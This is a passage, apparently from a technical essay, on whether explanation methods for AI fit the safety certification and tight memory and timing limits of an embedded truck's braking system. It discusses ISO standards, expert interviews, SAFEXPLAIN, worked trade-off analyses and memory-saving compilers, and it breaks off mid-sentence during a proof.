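ISO 26262 was written for programmed software. *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (Rueß, 2022) argued that safety engineering practice, including ISO 26262 and its aviation counterpart DO-178C, works only for deterministic systems in well-defined surroundings, usually with a human operator to fall back on. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, addresses part of this problem by extending the safety process to AI in road vehicles. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement than a full ISO standard.) It has the same audience as ISO 26262 and sets requirements for data sets, testing, monitoring in service and a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An explanation can be one piece of evidence for that argument, but it does not replace it.

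ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, comes closer to requiring explanations. According to *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024), the standard recommends analysing whether a network bases its decisions on relevant data or on artefacts. A manufacturer can make that analysis a pass-or-fail test. The analysis is done during development and can run on any computer, so it uses none of the vehicle's computing resources.

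### What safety engineering adds to the cost

If a manufacturer puts an explanation routine on the same chip as the brake software, safety standards make the routine a greater burden than its running time alone. ISO 26262 requires "freedom from interference", which means that a fault in one piece of software must not spread to another and cause it to violate a safety requirement.

A simple programming error, such as a wrong index, could make an explanation routine write its heatmap over the variable that holds the brake command. Engineers prevent this with a memory protection unit, a part of the processor that stops a routine from writing outside its own area of memory. They have to configure the unit, test it, and decide what the truck should do when the unit blocks a write.

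Interference in time is harder to rule out. A scheduler can give the brake priority, but the two routines still share the cache, the small fast memory that holds recently used data. After the explanation routine has filled the cache with its own data, the control code has to fetch what it needs from slower memory again. The 40 ms allowed for control may then be too short, so engineers have to establish a safe bound again with the explanation routine present. Saving pictures can cause longer delays. Erasing a block of Flash may take longer than a whole 100 ms cycle, and on many small chips the processor cannot read its program from the same Flash bank during the erase.

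The two routines also exchange data. CAM needs the last feature maps, which the next forward pass overwrites. If the explanation routine locks that memory while it works, perception has to wait. If it copies the maps instead, it uses another 28 kB of the truck's 184 kB.

The explanation routine also needs a bound on its execution time, at least if anyone relies on receiving the result. A bound is easy to set for methods such as CAM and LIME, which do the same amount of work every time. It is harder for a counterfactual explanation, which names a change to the input that would have altered the output. The program has to search for that change, and the number of attempts depends on the picture. Engineers can cap the attempts, but then some stops will have no explanation.

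This work is worth doing because otherwise the explanation code has to be developed as strictly as the brake software. ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. When software of different grades shares a chip and the manufacturer cannot show freedom from interference, all of it has to meet the highest grade present. A large explanation library written for research would probably have to be rewritten from scratch.

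Even with separation, whether the explanation itself needs certification depends on what people do with it. If the dashboard shows "strap detected, path clear" and the driver sets off towards a person, the wrong explanation has caused the accident, so the routine that chose the message is part of the safety function. A log that an investigator reads three weeks later can't cause an accident in this way. When explanations serve as evidence during development, the safety standards require engineers to justify their trust in the tool that produces them if a fault in the tool could hide a fault in the network.

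### Would a certifier accept an explanation as evidence?

Between January and March 2024, Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts who knew both AI certification and explanation methods, all from or living in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. They found the participants through their own professional networks and excluded two further interviews because the interviewees lacked expertise in one of the fields. Two researchers then coded the answers by theme.

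All 15 practitioners thought transparency important, as expected from how the researchers chose them. Several had seen explanation methods work. In one project the methods revealed errors in an image application, and in another they revealed bias in a text application. Other projects had failed because users found the explanations too complex, or because the methods could not handle time series, which most sensors produce. Many practitioners used SHAP because it is free and easy to run, although they doubted its reliability.

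Their expectations for certification were modest. Of the 15 participants, one expected explanation methods to have a medium to high impact, eight a medium impact, three a low to medium impact, and three a low impact. The paper calls the expected impact "limited", which fits the participants' comments better than their ratings, because most described the methods as a helpful asset alongside testing and other evidence. The table of interviews also shows a pattern that Fresz and colleagues do not discuss. The five participants who actively research explanation methods all gave ratings of medium or higher, while six of the other ten gave lower ones. Enthusiasm for the methods may come partly from working on them, though 15 people are too few to prove this.

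The participants' reasons for doubt are more informative than their ratings. Certification relies on comprehensive and correct information, and current explanations are neither. Different methods can give different explanations of the same output, and some give different results when run twice. Almost all participants believed that explainability cannot truly be measured, or can be measured only through user studies. Chazette and colleagues saw user studies as a strength, but questionnaires are of little use to a certifier who needs a threshold.

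Two participants raised a problem with the certification process. A certifier checks whether the manufacturer's evidence satisfies the standard and assumes the evidence is true. With ordinary software, false evidence usually means somebody made a mistake or lied, but an explanation method can produce false evidence even when nobody has done either. Somebody who wants to cheat can also make established methods produce almost any explanation. So either the manufacturer has to guarantee that the explanations are correct, which Fresz and colleagues consider hardly possible today, or the certifier has to understand the methods well enough to check.

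These doubts have little to do with the limits of small chips. A certifier has months, and engineers can compute as many explanations as they like on a workstation before the first truck enters service. Adding SRAM to the truck will not help if a heatmap computed on the workstation is already poor evidence.

### What SAFEXPLAIN built

The EU-funded project SAFEXPLAIN ("Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems based on AI") tried to close the gap from the engineering side. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) and five partners from research and industry ran it from October 2022 to 2025. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, safety standards do not suit the way engineers develop machine learning, and current machine-learning software is not fit for safety-critical systems. The partners therefore set out to change the development process, the software architecture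 and the use of the hardware together.

BSC's *Safexplain* lists software for diverse redundancy in a catalogue of products. The software runs AI models redundantly, with deliberate differences between the runs, so that a single hardware fault or wrong prediction is less likely to cause a failure. The project also worked on mixed criticality, which could directly benefit an explanation routine because it lets engineers certify each application to its own safety level instead of bringing everything up to the highest.

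insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) reported in July 2025 on a "Core Demo" that outsiders could try. Its intended uses included assisted braking in cars and the detection of anomalies in railway signalling. Full demonstrators for space, cars and railways were due that September, when SAFEXPLAIN (2025) also released a catalogue of scenarios that describe how each system's function should work in specific situations. The plan in BSC's *SAFEXPLAIN* included reviews by certification experts inside and outside the project.

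This is useful groundwork, but the project produced a demonstrator, not a certified product. BSC claims in its catalogue that the redundancy software "uniquely certifies solutions", but only an independent body can certify them. The project also worked with high-performance platforms. On the truck, a second run of the network would not fit into the 15 ms left in each cycle, so redundancy would hit the same limit as an explanation. Designers of small systems may have to choose which of the two gets the remaining time.

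CORDIS lists new ways to explain whether a prediction can be trusted among the project's aims, so "explainable" here also covers something different from a heatmap. If the control program receives that judgement and slows the truck down, the judgement works as a safety mechanism but hasn't helped anyone understand what happened. It becomes an explanation in the sense of Chazette and colleagues when a driver or an engineer reads it and understands why the truck slowed down.

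### Testing and verification compared with explanation

Many safety engineers would use spare processing time and development budget for something other than explanations. Fresz and colleagues' interviewees expected formal verification and uncertainty estimates to matter more than explanations for certification, and one thought explanation methods would be truly relevant only once they come with guarantees.

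Testing, at least, produces a number. Suppose the truck's manufacturer wants to show that the network misses fewer than one person in 10,000. If the true miss rate were p, the chance of passing n independent tests without a miss would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence this chance has to be at most 0.05 at p = 0.0001, which gives:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000

So 30,000 test pictures without a miss would be enough. Heatmaps can't support a statement of this kind, no matter how many there are. Formal verification can go further than testing and prove a property for every input in a defined set, for example that no brightness change of up to 5% makes the network fail to detect the person in a given picture.

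The calculation holds only if the test pictures represent the warehouse. Software testers normally assume that one case can stand for a whole class of similar cases, but one interviewee pointed out that this basic assumption fails for neural networks because nobody knows which pictures a network will treat alike. Formal verification often does not work for networks of realistic size.

Explanations can help with the first of these weaknesses. If everyone in the 30,000 pictures wore a yellow safety vest, a network that detects vests and ignores people would pass. A few heatmaps with bright vests and dark faces would alert the engineers, who could then test with people in ordinary clothes. The heatmaps would show which test was missing, but they would prove nothing about safety. EASA's guidance calls for both confidence in the model's performance and explainability, but it similarly puts performance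 first, treating that confidence as a prerequisite without which explainability is impractical.

The sceptics who prefer verification are also addressing the certifier's question of how the brake behaves in general. They have the better case on that question, and an explanation routine on the truck would add little. But the maintenance engineer who looks at the truck after the stop at 14:07 needs to know what caused that stop. She can't learn whether the lens was dirty from a proof that the network tolerates a 5% change in brightness, or from a perfect score on 30,000 pictures.

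## What does a trade-off analysis decide, and what does it take for granted?

Generating an explanation of the truck's braking takes processor time and memory that the brake software also needs. Engineers usually settle such conflicts by trade-off analysis, in which they compare the available designs and choose one.

Suppose the engineers have to choose a camera for the truck. They first list the requirements, then score the available cameras against them. The camera must deliver each picture within 20 ms, a limit they will not relax, and it should be cheap and see far in dim light. The figures in this example are made up.

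| Camera | Delay | Price | Range in dim light |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 15 ms | €40 | 6 m |
| Q | 15 ms | €70 | 9 m |
| R | 15 ms | €90 | 8 m |
| S | 50 ms | €30 | 12 m |

Camera S is the cheapest and sees farthest, but it is too slow, so the engineers discard it. The other three make up the feasible set, the known designs that satisfy every requirement that cannot be relaxed. Within that set, Q costs less than R and sees farther. In the terms of *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), R is Pareto-dominated, because another design is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. No feasible design dominates P or Q, so they form the Pareto frontier.

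The last step needs weights, which express how much one quality is worth in terms of another. Q costs €30 more than P and has three metres more range, so it is the better choice only for a buyer who values each extra metre at more than €10.

The analysis has narrowed four cameras to two, and the choice between them depends on one question about money. It could not have found a fifth camera that costs €40 and sees nine metres. That hardly matters for cameras, because manufacturers have worked on them for decades and sell thousands of models.

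The requirements are harder to list when the product is an explanation. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, suggest specifying the explanation's source, depth and scope. The source is either the process that made the decision or a separate account that merely fits it. The depth depends on whether the explanation covers only how the model used its input or also how training produced the model. The scope is either one decision or the system's behaviour more widely. They think accident investigators need the true reasons, while a user surprised by a service robot may be better served by an account that is easy to accept. Giving the truck's driver that kind of account is risky, because the driver may believe a plausible but false message and set off again.

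### Performance against explainability

The best-known trade-off in the field concerns the choice of model. Large neural networks often predict more accurately than interpretable models such as small decision trees. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) formulates this trade-off as the claim that, for some real-world tasks, increasing a model's performance necessarily decreases its explainability, and vice versa.

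They think this version leaves out development time. They wrote partly in answer to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who holds that a readable model can usually perform just as well. In their extended version, PET+, the trade-off holds for a given amount of development time. With more time, developers may achieve a Pareto improvement, where one quality gets better and the other gets no worse. For example, they might find more informative inputs for a readable model, or study a network's inner workings until they can explain it.

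A team with two weeks therefore faces a different trade-off frontier from a team with two years. Crook and colleagues illustrate this with an idealised drawing with no measurements, and say only that more time *may* help. How far and how soon a given frontier would move remains open.

Development time is also a different resource from the 15 ms in the truck's cycle. Computing a heatmap after the forward pass uses processor time and memory but doesn't change the accuracy of the network's predictions. Accuracy suffers only if the engineers shrink the network to make room. To fit an explanation that takes 30 ms in every cycle, they would have to cut perception from 45 ms to 30 ms, and the smaller network might miss more people. So a designer of embedded systems has to add run-time resources to the three dimensions of PET+.

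### A checklist of side effects

An analysis also goes wrong if the engineers leave a requirement off the list. Chazette and colleagues offer their catalogue of 57 qualities as a checklist for avoiding this. The catalogue marks each quality with a plus sign if explainability can help it, a minus sign if explainability can harm it, or both if either is possible.

Most of the signs are positive. For example, explanations can help developers find faults and auditors inspect a system. Seven qualities have only a minus sign: efficiency, real-time capability, development cost, complexity, adaptability, extensibility and the protection of trade secrets. Adaptability and extensibility have one because a change to the system may require a change to the explanation module as well. Portability has both signs. Its minus sign is there because a visual explanation cannot move to a machine without a display,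 which applies directly to small devices.

The first two of those seven are easy to sacrifice on a desktop computer with power to spare, but they are the scarcest of all on the truck. The catalogue also doesn't distinguish between explainability methods. Its minus sign for efficiency applies to both CAM, which adds almost nothing to the truck's forward pass, and LIME, which adds 45 seconds.

### How practitioners decide

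Umm-e-Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, interviewed 14 people who work with machine learning at 11 companies. Eight were data scientists, four worked in the car industry, and nine of the companies were German.

Nine participants described a trade-off between explainability and security or privacy. One gave the example of a system that detects fraudulent car insurance claims, where a detailed explanation would teach fraudsters how to avoid detection. Seven mentioned a trade-off with accuracy, and six mentioned one with performance and resources. When asked about challenges, three named resource constraints, such as explaining the output of a large system that processes data in real time.

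These counts are of what participants chose to mention, and the researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and referrals. The counts are evidence that practitioners expect a trade-off with accuracy, but nobody measured one. A data scientist in the car industry said that "better explainability leads to poor results", but he may have been describing his own projects or repeating a common belief. Seven participants also complained that there was no standard approach, so they decided case by case.

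Embedded engineers had described much the same habit a few years earlier. *Quality attribute trade-offs in the embedded systems industry* (Sas and Avgeriou, 2020) reports on interviews and a group discussion involving 20 engineers at six companies, whose products included drones, medical implants and smart glasses. None of the engineers used a formal method for trade-offs, such as ATAM, a structured review of a software architecture. Software architects usually decided from experience, test results and logged running times, because they had no time for more before the next release or demonstration.

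The qualities that show while a system runs usually took priority over maintainability, the ease of changing the software later. In one case, engineers built a system in layers so that they could change each layer separately. As they added layers, tasks stopped finishing within their time slots. The engineers let some code bypass the layers, which made it fast enough but harder to maintain, and they did this again because it worked so well.

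Some of these choices had drawbacks that nobody had considered. One engineer made the software save data faster, knowing that the code would become harder to understand. He later found that adding a new type of measurement had become very slow. Most participants had difficulty even identifying the trade-offs they had made.

The study did not cover explainability, which would probably fare as badly as maintainability when a deadline is close. A customer at a demonstration sees whether the truck brakes, but is unlikely to ask why it stopped three weeks earlier.

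Some participants also wanted a tool that warns them when processor use stays above a limit, which in the study's example is 85% for more than ten seconds. They wanted spare capacity for future functions and, in critical systems, for emergencies. Control and perception already use 85% of the truck's cycle, so these engineers would have wanted to reserve the remaining 15 ms for those purposes.

### A selection procedure for microcontrollers

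Dehghani and colleagues' framework is more systematic. It carries out the whole procedure for explanation methods on a microcontroller, with the skin-lesion classifier as its test case.

The requirements come as one of three profiles. "Clinical" puts most weight on the quality of the explanation, "TinyML" on low resource use, and "Balanced" weights them about equally. For each profile, a language model proposes up to five methods from a catalogue. Fixed rules then check each method's estimated memory use against the headroom in the hardware profile, and can limit the number of forward passes. They also keep off the device any method that the catalogue assigns to a separate host computer, which removed Grad-CAM and two related methods. Every method that passed was CAM or a simplified version of it, such as a heatmap with a coarser grid, one that keeps only the strongest cells, or one in black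 and white.

To score fidelity, the researchers rank the patches of a picture by their brightness in the heatmap. They blur the patches in that order, in 20 steps, and record how the network's score for its original answer falls. In a faithful heatmap the top patches matter most, so the score falls early and the area under the curve (AUC) is small. They also run the test in reverse, starting from a blurred picture and restoring the top patches first, where a large area is better. A third measure, AOPC, is the average drop in the score during blurring. The fidelity of a method m is the average of the three:

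F(m) = ⅓ × [ AUC_insertion + AOPC + (1 − AUC_deletion) ]

Before averaging, they rescale each measure so that the worst method in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1.

AOPC adds little information beyond the deletion area, because both come from the same curve. In all the results the paper lists, the two unscaled values add up to about 2.305, so a method that does well on one does equally well on the other, and the formula in effect counts deletion twice and insertion once.

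Because the scores are rescaled, a fidelity of 0.94 means that the method scored near the top of this group, not that its heatmaps are 94% correct. If somebody added a much better method, the 0.94 would fall even though the heatmaps had not changed. A buyer who wants to write a minimum fidelity into a contract therefore needs a scale with fixed end points.

To measure stability, the researchers shifted each picture by a few pixels, added slight noise, and scored how similar the new heatmap was to the old one, with 1 meaning identical. They tested 67 configurations on 2,004 pictures, and a few of the results show how the two measures diverge.

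| Heatmap | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| CAM, full grid of 49 cells | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| CAM in black and white, low threshold | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| CAM in black and white, high threshold | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| CAM, strongest cell only | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| CAM reduced to a single value | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The heatmap in the last row gives the whole picture one value and looks the same for every picture, so it is perfectly stable but explains nothing. A version of it is on the Pareto frontier in all three profiles because no informative heatmap is as stable. Dehghani and colleagues point this out and warn against treating a place on the frontier as a sign of quality. The filter would have removed this heatmap if its rules had included a minimum fidelity.

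Many configurations are on the frontier. It holds 16 of the 55 configurations with complete data in the TinyML profile, 12 of 45 in Clinical and 13 of 45 in Balanced. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares explanation methods for tabular data by running time and accuracy. In that comparison, five methods share the frontier for one model, and three share it for another model trained on the same data. The paper describes a place on the frontier as an "excellent" trade-off, which is too generous because many methods can share the frontier and a method can drop off it when the model changes.

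The weakest part of the framework is its cost score, which relies on times measured on the researchers' own computer and not on a microcontroller. For a batch of 16 pictures, the largest listed difference from CAM is 0.2 ms, while CAM's own time varied by about 2 ms between the runs for the three profiles. The researchers compared methods only within a run, but rescaling stretches these small differences over the range from 0 to 1, so they dominate the cost score. The order of the methods could easily be different on a Cortex-M7.

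The language model chose CAM in all three profiles, but the rules allowed no other choice. Its selection for each profile had to include the configuration with the highest fidelity, and CAM won any tie because it used fewer resources. The profiles' different weights did not affect that choice.

The framework is still better than the habits that Sas and Avgeriou found, because its rules are explicit and an engineer can check why it excluded a method. Its answer for this classifier is sensible, since CAM is the most faithful method tested and also needs the fewest resources. However, the framework can only choose from the methods in its catalogue, and most of the 67 configurations are variations on one idea. The tests also didn't include any doctors looking at the heatmaps, although the explanations are meant for them.

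### Three methods and an empty feasible set

CAM was available because the classifier's network has a suitable final layer. Suppose the truck's manufacturer switches to a network without one, so CAM no longer works, and the buyer wants an explanation of the decision in every cycle so that an investigator can follow what led up to a stop. Each explanation then has to fit into the 15 ms of slack in its cycle and have a fidelity of at least 0.6 on a scale that the contract defines. The engineers know three methods, whose figures are again made up.

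| Method | Fidelity | Processor time | Fidelity of at least 0.6? | Within 15 ms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 45 s | Yes | No |
| B | 0.7 | 30 ms | Yes | No |
| C | 0.4 | 5 ms | No | Yes |

No method meets both requirements, so the feasible set is empty. The Pareto step can't narrow the choice, because each gain in fidelity takes more time and so none of the three methods dominates another.

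A careless team could still get a winner from the weights. If fidelity counts for half and speed for half, with speed measured as 1 − time/45 s, the scores are:

A: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45

B: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.999 ≈ 0.85

C: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.000 ≈ 0.70

Method B gets the highest weighted score, but it gives the truck 115 ms of work in every 100 ms cycle. A weighted sum lets a high score on one quality make up for a failure on another, which is fine for the price of a camera but not for a hard deadline. The engineers therefore have to discard infeasible designs before they apply any weights, and here that rules out every design.

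The analysis can only show that a requirement must be relaxed and describe the possible concessions. If the buyer accepts a fidelity of 0.4, method C fits, but its heatmaps will more often point to the wrong part of the picture. If the buyer accepts an explanation of every second decision, method B can spread its 30 ms over two cycles, but this leaves no reserve for anything else. The manufacturer could also pay for a faster chip and test the system again. Which option is least bad depends on what the explanations are for, and the people who need them have to decide that.

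The empty set rules out only the three known methods. The engineers would have a solution if somebody made B twice as fast, or raised C's fidelity by 0.2 while adding no more than 10 ms. They can't learn from the table whether either improvement is realistic, because it would look the same whether B was a first attempt that nobody had tried to speed up or was already as fast as any such method can be.

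Crook and colleagues propose a way for a trade-off analysis to include development work as an option. They treat the developers' choices as a sequence of actions over time. At each step, the system in use has a cost, which is lower the better the system performs and the more explainable it is. The developers try to minimise their regret, which is the difference between the total cost of their actions and that of the best sequence they could have chosen.

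Suppose the truck has two more years of production, and its small team can either put method C into the truck now or work on a better method for six months. Assume the loss is 10 units for a month without explanations, 6 for a month with C, and 3 for a month with the better method.

- C from the start: 24 × 6 = 144
- Six months of work, with success: 6 × 10 + 18 × 3 = 114
- Six months of work, without success, then C: 6 × 10 + 18 × 6 = 168

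A team that settled for C has a regret of 30 if the better method was achievable, and a team that tried for it has a regret of 24 if it was not. If p is the probability of success, trying is the better choice when 168 − 54p is less than 144, which is when p is above about 44%.

This calculation has the same weakness as any weighted sum, so the brake's deadline has to remain a fixed limit outside it. The calculation also needs a value for p, which the engineers can't get from the scores of methods A, B and C. To estimate p, they have to know why those methods are slow or inaccurate and how much work people have already done to improve them.

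## Why might these constraints call for research instead?

When no known explanation method fits within the truck's resource limits, a trade-off analysis leaves the manufacturer to decide which requirement to relax. The manufacturer, or someone else, could also look for a new method that fits.

### Who argues for research?

Requirements engineers tend to recommend trade-off analysis. In *How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?*, Chazette, Klünder and colleagues (2022) reviewed 79 papers and interviewed 19 software practitioners. They identified six core activities for building an explainable system, including trade-off analysis. They advise companies to rely on familiar practices, because software professionals worry most about time and money. They also ask for studies of the technical side of development, but don't tie this request to scarce memory or processor time.

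In *Explainable software systems*, Chazette and colleagues do mention the memory and computing time that explanations use. They again recommend a trade-off analysis, which ranks requirements by the stakeholders' goals and the project's constraints. According to *A Survey on XAI for 5G and Beyond Security* (2022), performance takes priority over explainability on small devices in mobile networks. The survey recommends measuring the trade-off so that developers can make an informed choice about which requirements to meet and which "to neglect".

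The closest thing to a call for research came from a 2019 seminar on cyber-physical systems, which are networked embedded systems such as self-driving cars and smart grids. Its report, *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), calls for "fundamental, interdisciplinary research" to make these systems more explainable. The participants observed that several research communities were working on the problem with little contact. In 2021, experts from research and industry also described a need to promote such research in a roadmap they submitted to the German research ministry. It was later published as SafeTRANS's *Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI Based Safety Critical Applications*. Rueß lists the conflict between simple, transparent algorithms and powerful, opaque ones among the open challenges for embodied systems, which makes the trade-off itself a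 subject for research.

Liberis and Lane write that running neural networks on microcontrollers has required "specialised research", though they were concerned with the networks themselves, not with explanations.

The argument below is a reconstruction that combines these pieces, and none of the people above should be assumed to endorse all of it.

1. Some requirements on both sides of the conflict may not be relaxed.
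2. The Pareto frontier records the designs that people know today, not all the designs that are possible.
3. A trade-off analysis ranks known designs and creates no new ones.
4. People who accept a loss have less reason to remove it.

If all four hold and the feasible set is empty, somebody should do research. They are not equally well supported.

### Are both sides really fixed?

The truck's deadline is fixed, because a late brake can injure somebody. The requirement for an explanation is less often fixed.

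Explainability can be a fixed requirement. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), many experts who work with language software found the conflict between performance and explainability less critical when little is at stake, because performance is then the main requirement. In fields such as medicine and law, users need both. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes an even stricter case. The EU's Court of Justice excluded opaque machine learning from certain uses that strongly affect people's rights, because the human users could not understand the reasons for a particular output. In those uses, predictive performance had to come second to explanation.

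The rules for embedded systems are rarely that strict. The AI Act doesn't require an explanation of every output, and EASA sees no need for one during an emergency. An investigator may well have to find out why the truck stopped, but that doesn't mean the chip has to produce the answer within 15 ms. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of surveys, similarly distinguishes plant operators, who need to understand an explanation quickly, from scientists, who may be willing to spend considerable time on one.

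The engineers have to establish for each requirement separately that it cannot be relaxed. If the buyer wrote "in every cycle" into the contract without much thought, asking them to change it may make a research project unnecessary.

### Can a trade-off analysis produce a new design?

By definition, the frontier contains only known designs. Bohlender and Köhl make the related point that explaining something may be an "enormous practical challenge" even when it is explainable in theory. But the lack of a known design gives very little reason to expect that research will find one. For example, there is no feasible design for a perpetual-motion machine, and no amount of research will produce one.

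The ranking step in trade-off analysis creates nothing new, but the meetings around it can. Chazette and colleagues recommend workshops and brainstorming sessions with the team, and they stress that the effect of explainability on other qualities depends on design decisions. In such a workshop, somebody might suggest replacing the last layer of the truck's network so that CAM works again, which would be a new design for the truck made from known parts. An afternoon's workshop is much less likely to produce an entirely new explanation method.

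### Does accepting a loss stop people from removing it?

This is the weakest premise, because it makes a claim about human behaviour without any measurements to support it.

Some anecdotal evidence supports this. The engineers in Sas and Avgeriou's study kept bypassing their software layers once the shortcut had worked. Liberis and Lane give another example in the history of their own method, whose central trick first appeared in 2018 as a way to save memory in one particular network. The trick largely fell out of use on phones because they have plenty of memory, but people returned to it for microcontrollers, where buying more memory is harder.

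But a published trade-off can also attract researchers. Liberis and Lane plot their results as memory use against accuracy, aiming to beat the existing networks. Singh and Roy likewise start by complaining that devices compute new explanations for inputs that resemble earlier ones, discard each explanation after use, and rely on methods that come from data centres and don't adapt to different small devices. They then propose a service that addresses these problems.

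A loss therefore seems most likely to persist if nobody writes it down. If the truck's engineers record only that they "balanced explainability and performance", researchers won't know that method B missed the limit by 15 ms and that this is a gap they could try to close.

### How research made room for neural networks on microcontrollers

A few years ago, engineers who wanted to run an image network on a microcontroller faced a similar conflict. They could shrink the network and lose accuracy, add a memory chip and use more power, or send the data to a server and give up some privacy and autonomy. Pex, the compiler that Liberis and Lane presented in 2022, gave them another option. (A compiler translates a program, in this case a neural network, into instructions for a particular chip.)

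Pex changes the order in which the chip does its calculations. A typical block of the network MobileNet-v2 has three main steps. The first expands the data into 144 feature maps, the second filters each map separately, and the third combines the filtered maps into a smaller number. Ordinary software finishes each step before it starts the next. During the second step, it has to hold all 144 maps in memory before and after filtering, along with an earlier result that the network uses later. Together, these take 52.7 KB in Liberis and Lane's example.

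But filtering one map doesn't require any of the others. Pex therefore computes a single map, filters it, adds its contribution to the output of the third step, and discards it before computing the next one. The block's output is complete after 144 rounds, with a peak memory use of only 8.5 KB. The chip does no extra multiplications, because it still computes every value only once.

Liberis and Lane call this partial execution. To apply it to any network, Pex sorts the layers into those that process each map separately and those that combine maps. Layers that combine maps can only start or end such a loop. The compiler searches the permitted schedules for the one with the lowest peak memory use, which takes seconds for typical networks. Developers can also use Pex with pruning, which removes the least important feature maps. Pex reports which layer uses the most memory, the pruning program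 removes maps there, and Pex computes a new schedule.

For MobileNet-v2 on a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object, partial execution alone reduced peak memory from 1,505 kB to 376 kB. Adding pruning reduced it to 276 kB, while accuracy fell from 71.5% to 71.2%. The largest reduction was by a factor of 10.5, for a network that recognises spoken keywords, compared with an earlier one of the same accuracy.

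The largest of these savings depend on rounding. The output of the third step builds up over many rounds, and software normally keeps such running sums as 32-bit numbers until they are complete. Storing a whole layer that way takes four times as much memory as storing it in 8-bit numbers. For a network that detects people, Pex reduced memory use from 768 kB to 307 kB with exact sums, and to 192 kB with sums rounded to 8 bits. Rounding introduced small errors, but Liberis and Lane trained the network to compensate, and its accuracy stayed at 90.1%.

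They also fitted a person detector for 80-by-80-pixel images into 32 kB. If such a network were good enough for the truck, it would free 168 of the 200 kB reserved for perception and raise the headroom from 184 kB to 352 kB. Partial execution would not free any processor time, though. It saves memory by discarding intermediate values early, but a gradient-based explanation needs those values for its backward pass and could therefore lose much of the saving.

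Microcontrollers can now also train small image networks, as the ESP32-S3 board did with the help of its external memory chip.

### Is this a good precedent for explanations?

Pex shows that a trade-off frontier can move a long way even when the hardware stays the same. It gives much better support than a general appeal to progress would for the premise that some possible designs are still unknown.

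The researchers had two advantages, however. They could see where memory was wasted, because much of the problem came from the software finishing one layer before starting the next. They could also measure success in kilobytes and correct answers. Explanation researchers have no equally accepted measure. For example, Dehghani and colleagues' fidelity score depends on which other methods are in the comparison.

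We also can't tell from a precedent chosen because it succeeded how many similar projects failed. Research gave the engineers better options, but they still had to trade accuracy against memory. When Liberis and Lane limited memory to 128 kB, their best networks reached about 65% accuracy on the test with 1,000 kinds of object, compared with 71% at 276 kB.

### What about the delivery date?

A manufacturer that has to deliver trucks in three months can't wait for the results of doctoral research. Its engineers have to relax a requirement, buy different hardware or leave out a function, so trade-off analysis is the right approach for that product.

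But the manufacturer can decide differently for the next generation of trucks. It can ship method C now while a university works on a better method, or start that work itself if the remaining production run is long enough. Chazette and colleagues note in their interview study that practitioners often fail to adopt research results because they can't fit them into a busy working day. A better explanation method helps only if the truck's engineers can use it, and an automatic compiler such as Pex is easier to adopt than a trick that somebody has to program by hand for each network.

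### Is research the best use of the money?

Often it isn't, because hardware is cheap. Liberis and Lane list a Raspberry Pi 4 at $35, a Cortex-M7 board at $9 and a smaller Cortex-M4 board at $3. Suppose a research project costs $500,000, and the manufacturer plans to build 5,000 trucks. Adding a Raspberry Pi to each truck to compute explanations would cost:

5,000 × $35 = $175,000

The manufacturer should probably buy the computers. The sum looks different for a company that makes ten million sensors and would have to replace the $3 board with the $9 board:

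10,000,000 × $6 = $60 million

The research would then be worth funding even if it had only a 1 in 100 chance of making the larger board unnecessary. These sums leave out testing the new hardware for safety, which would strengthen the case for research, and testing the new method, which would weaken it. They also leave out energy use: the larger board draws 0.3 W and the smaller one 0.1 W, so a battery-powered sensor might not be able to use the larger board at any price.

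One company's sales may not justify a project that would benefit the whole industry, since competitors can use a published method for free. This is an argument for public funding, so it makes sense to send a research roadmap to a ministry. But a ministry can also spend the money on testing and formal verification, which serve the certifier better than explanations do.

### Explanations will always cost something

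CERRE makes this objection, saying that explainability "will always generate a cost" that somebody has to weigh against its benefits. The benefits are large when investigators look into a serious accident and small when a viewer wonders why Netflix recommended a series.

That seems right, but the truck's explanation only has to take less than 15 ms. The standard methods range from almost no extra computation to more than an hour, so a particular explanation may fit within that limit even though all of them add some computation. CERRE itself expects the trade-off between explainability and performance to become less pronounced as data scientists develop models that take explainability into account from the start.

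Designers can also accept that explanations use resources, and keep that work separate from urgent tasks. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) proposes this for small gateways that block attacks on a network. The gateway may act against an attack at once, within set limits, and the explanation follows separately for people to review. This is still a plan, and its effect on delays and queues has yet to be tested. It also does not reduce the time people spend on explanations, which CERRE includes in their cost.

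### Does mathematics rule out a better explanation?

No research can get past a mathematical proof, so it matters what has been proved. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, show that four things cannot all be true at once:

- The AI works in a complex environment.
- It performs well.
- People can understand the explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful to the AI's behaviour.

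The proof's measure of performance is the probability Q that the AI gives to the right output Y for an input X. Its measure of complexity is C(Y | X), the length of the shortest program that produces the right output from the input. A completely faithful explanation e is a text from which a fixed program can calculate the AI's output probabilities to any desired precision. Understanding is hard to define mathematically, so the proof relies on the condition that an explanation must be short to be understandable. If no short explanation exists, then no understandable one does either.

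The result is an inequality between averages, written E. Here |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, L is the number of bits per character, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the AI:

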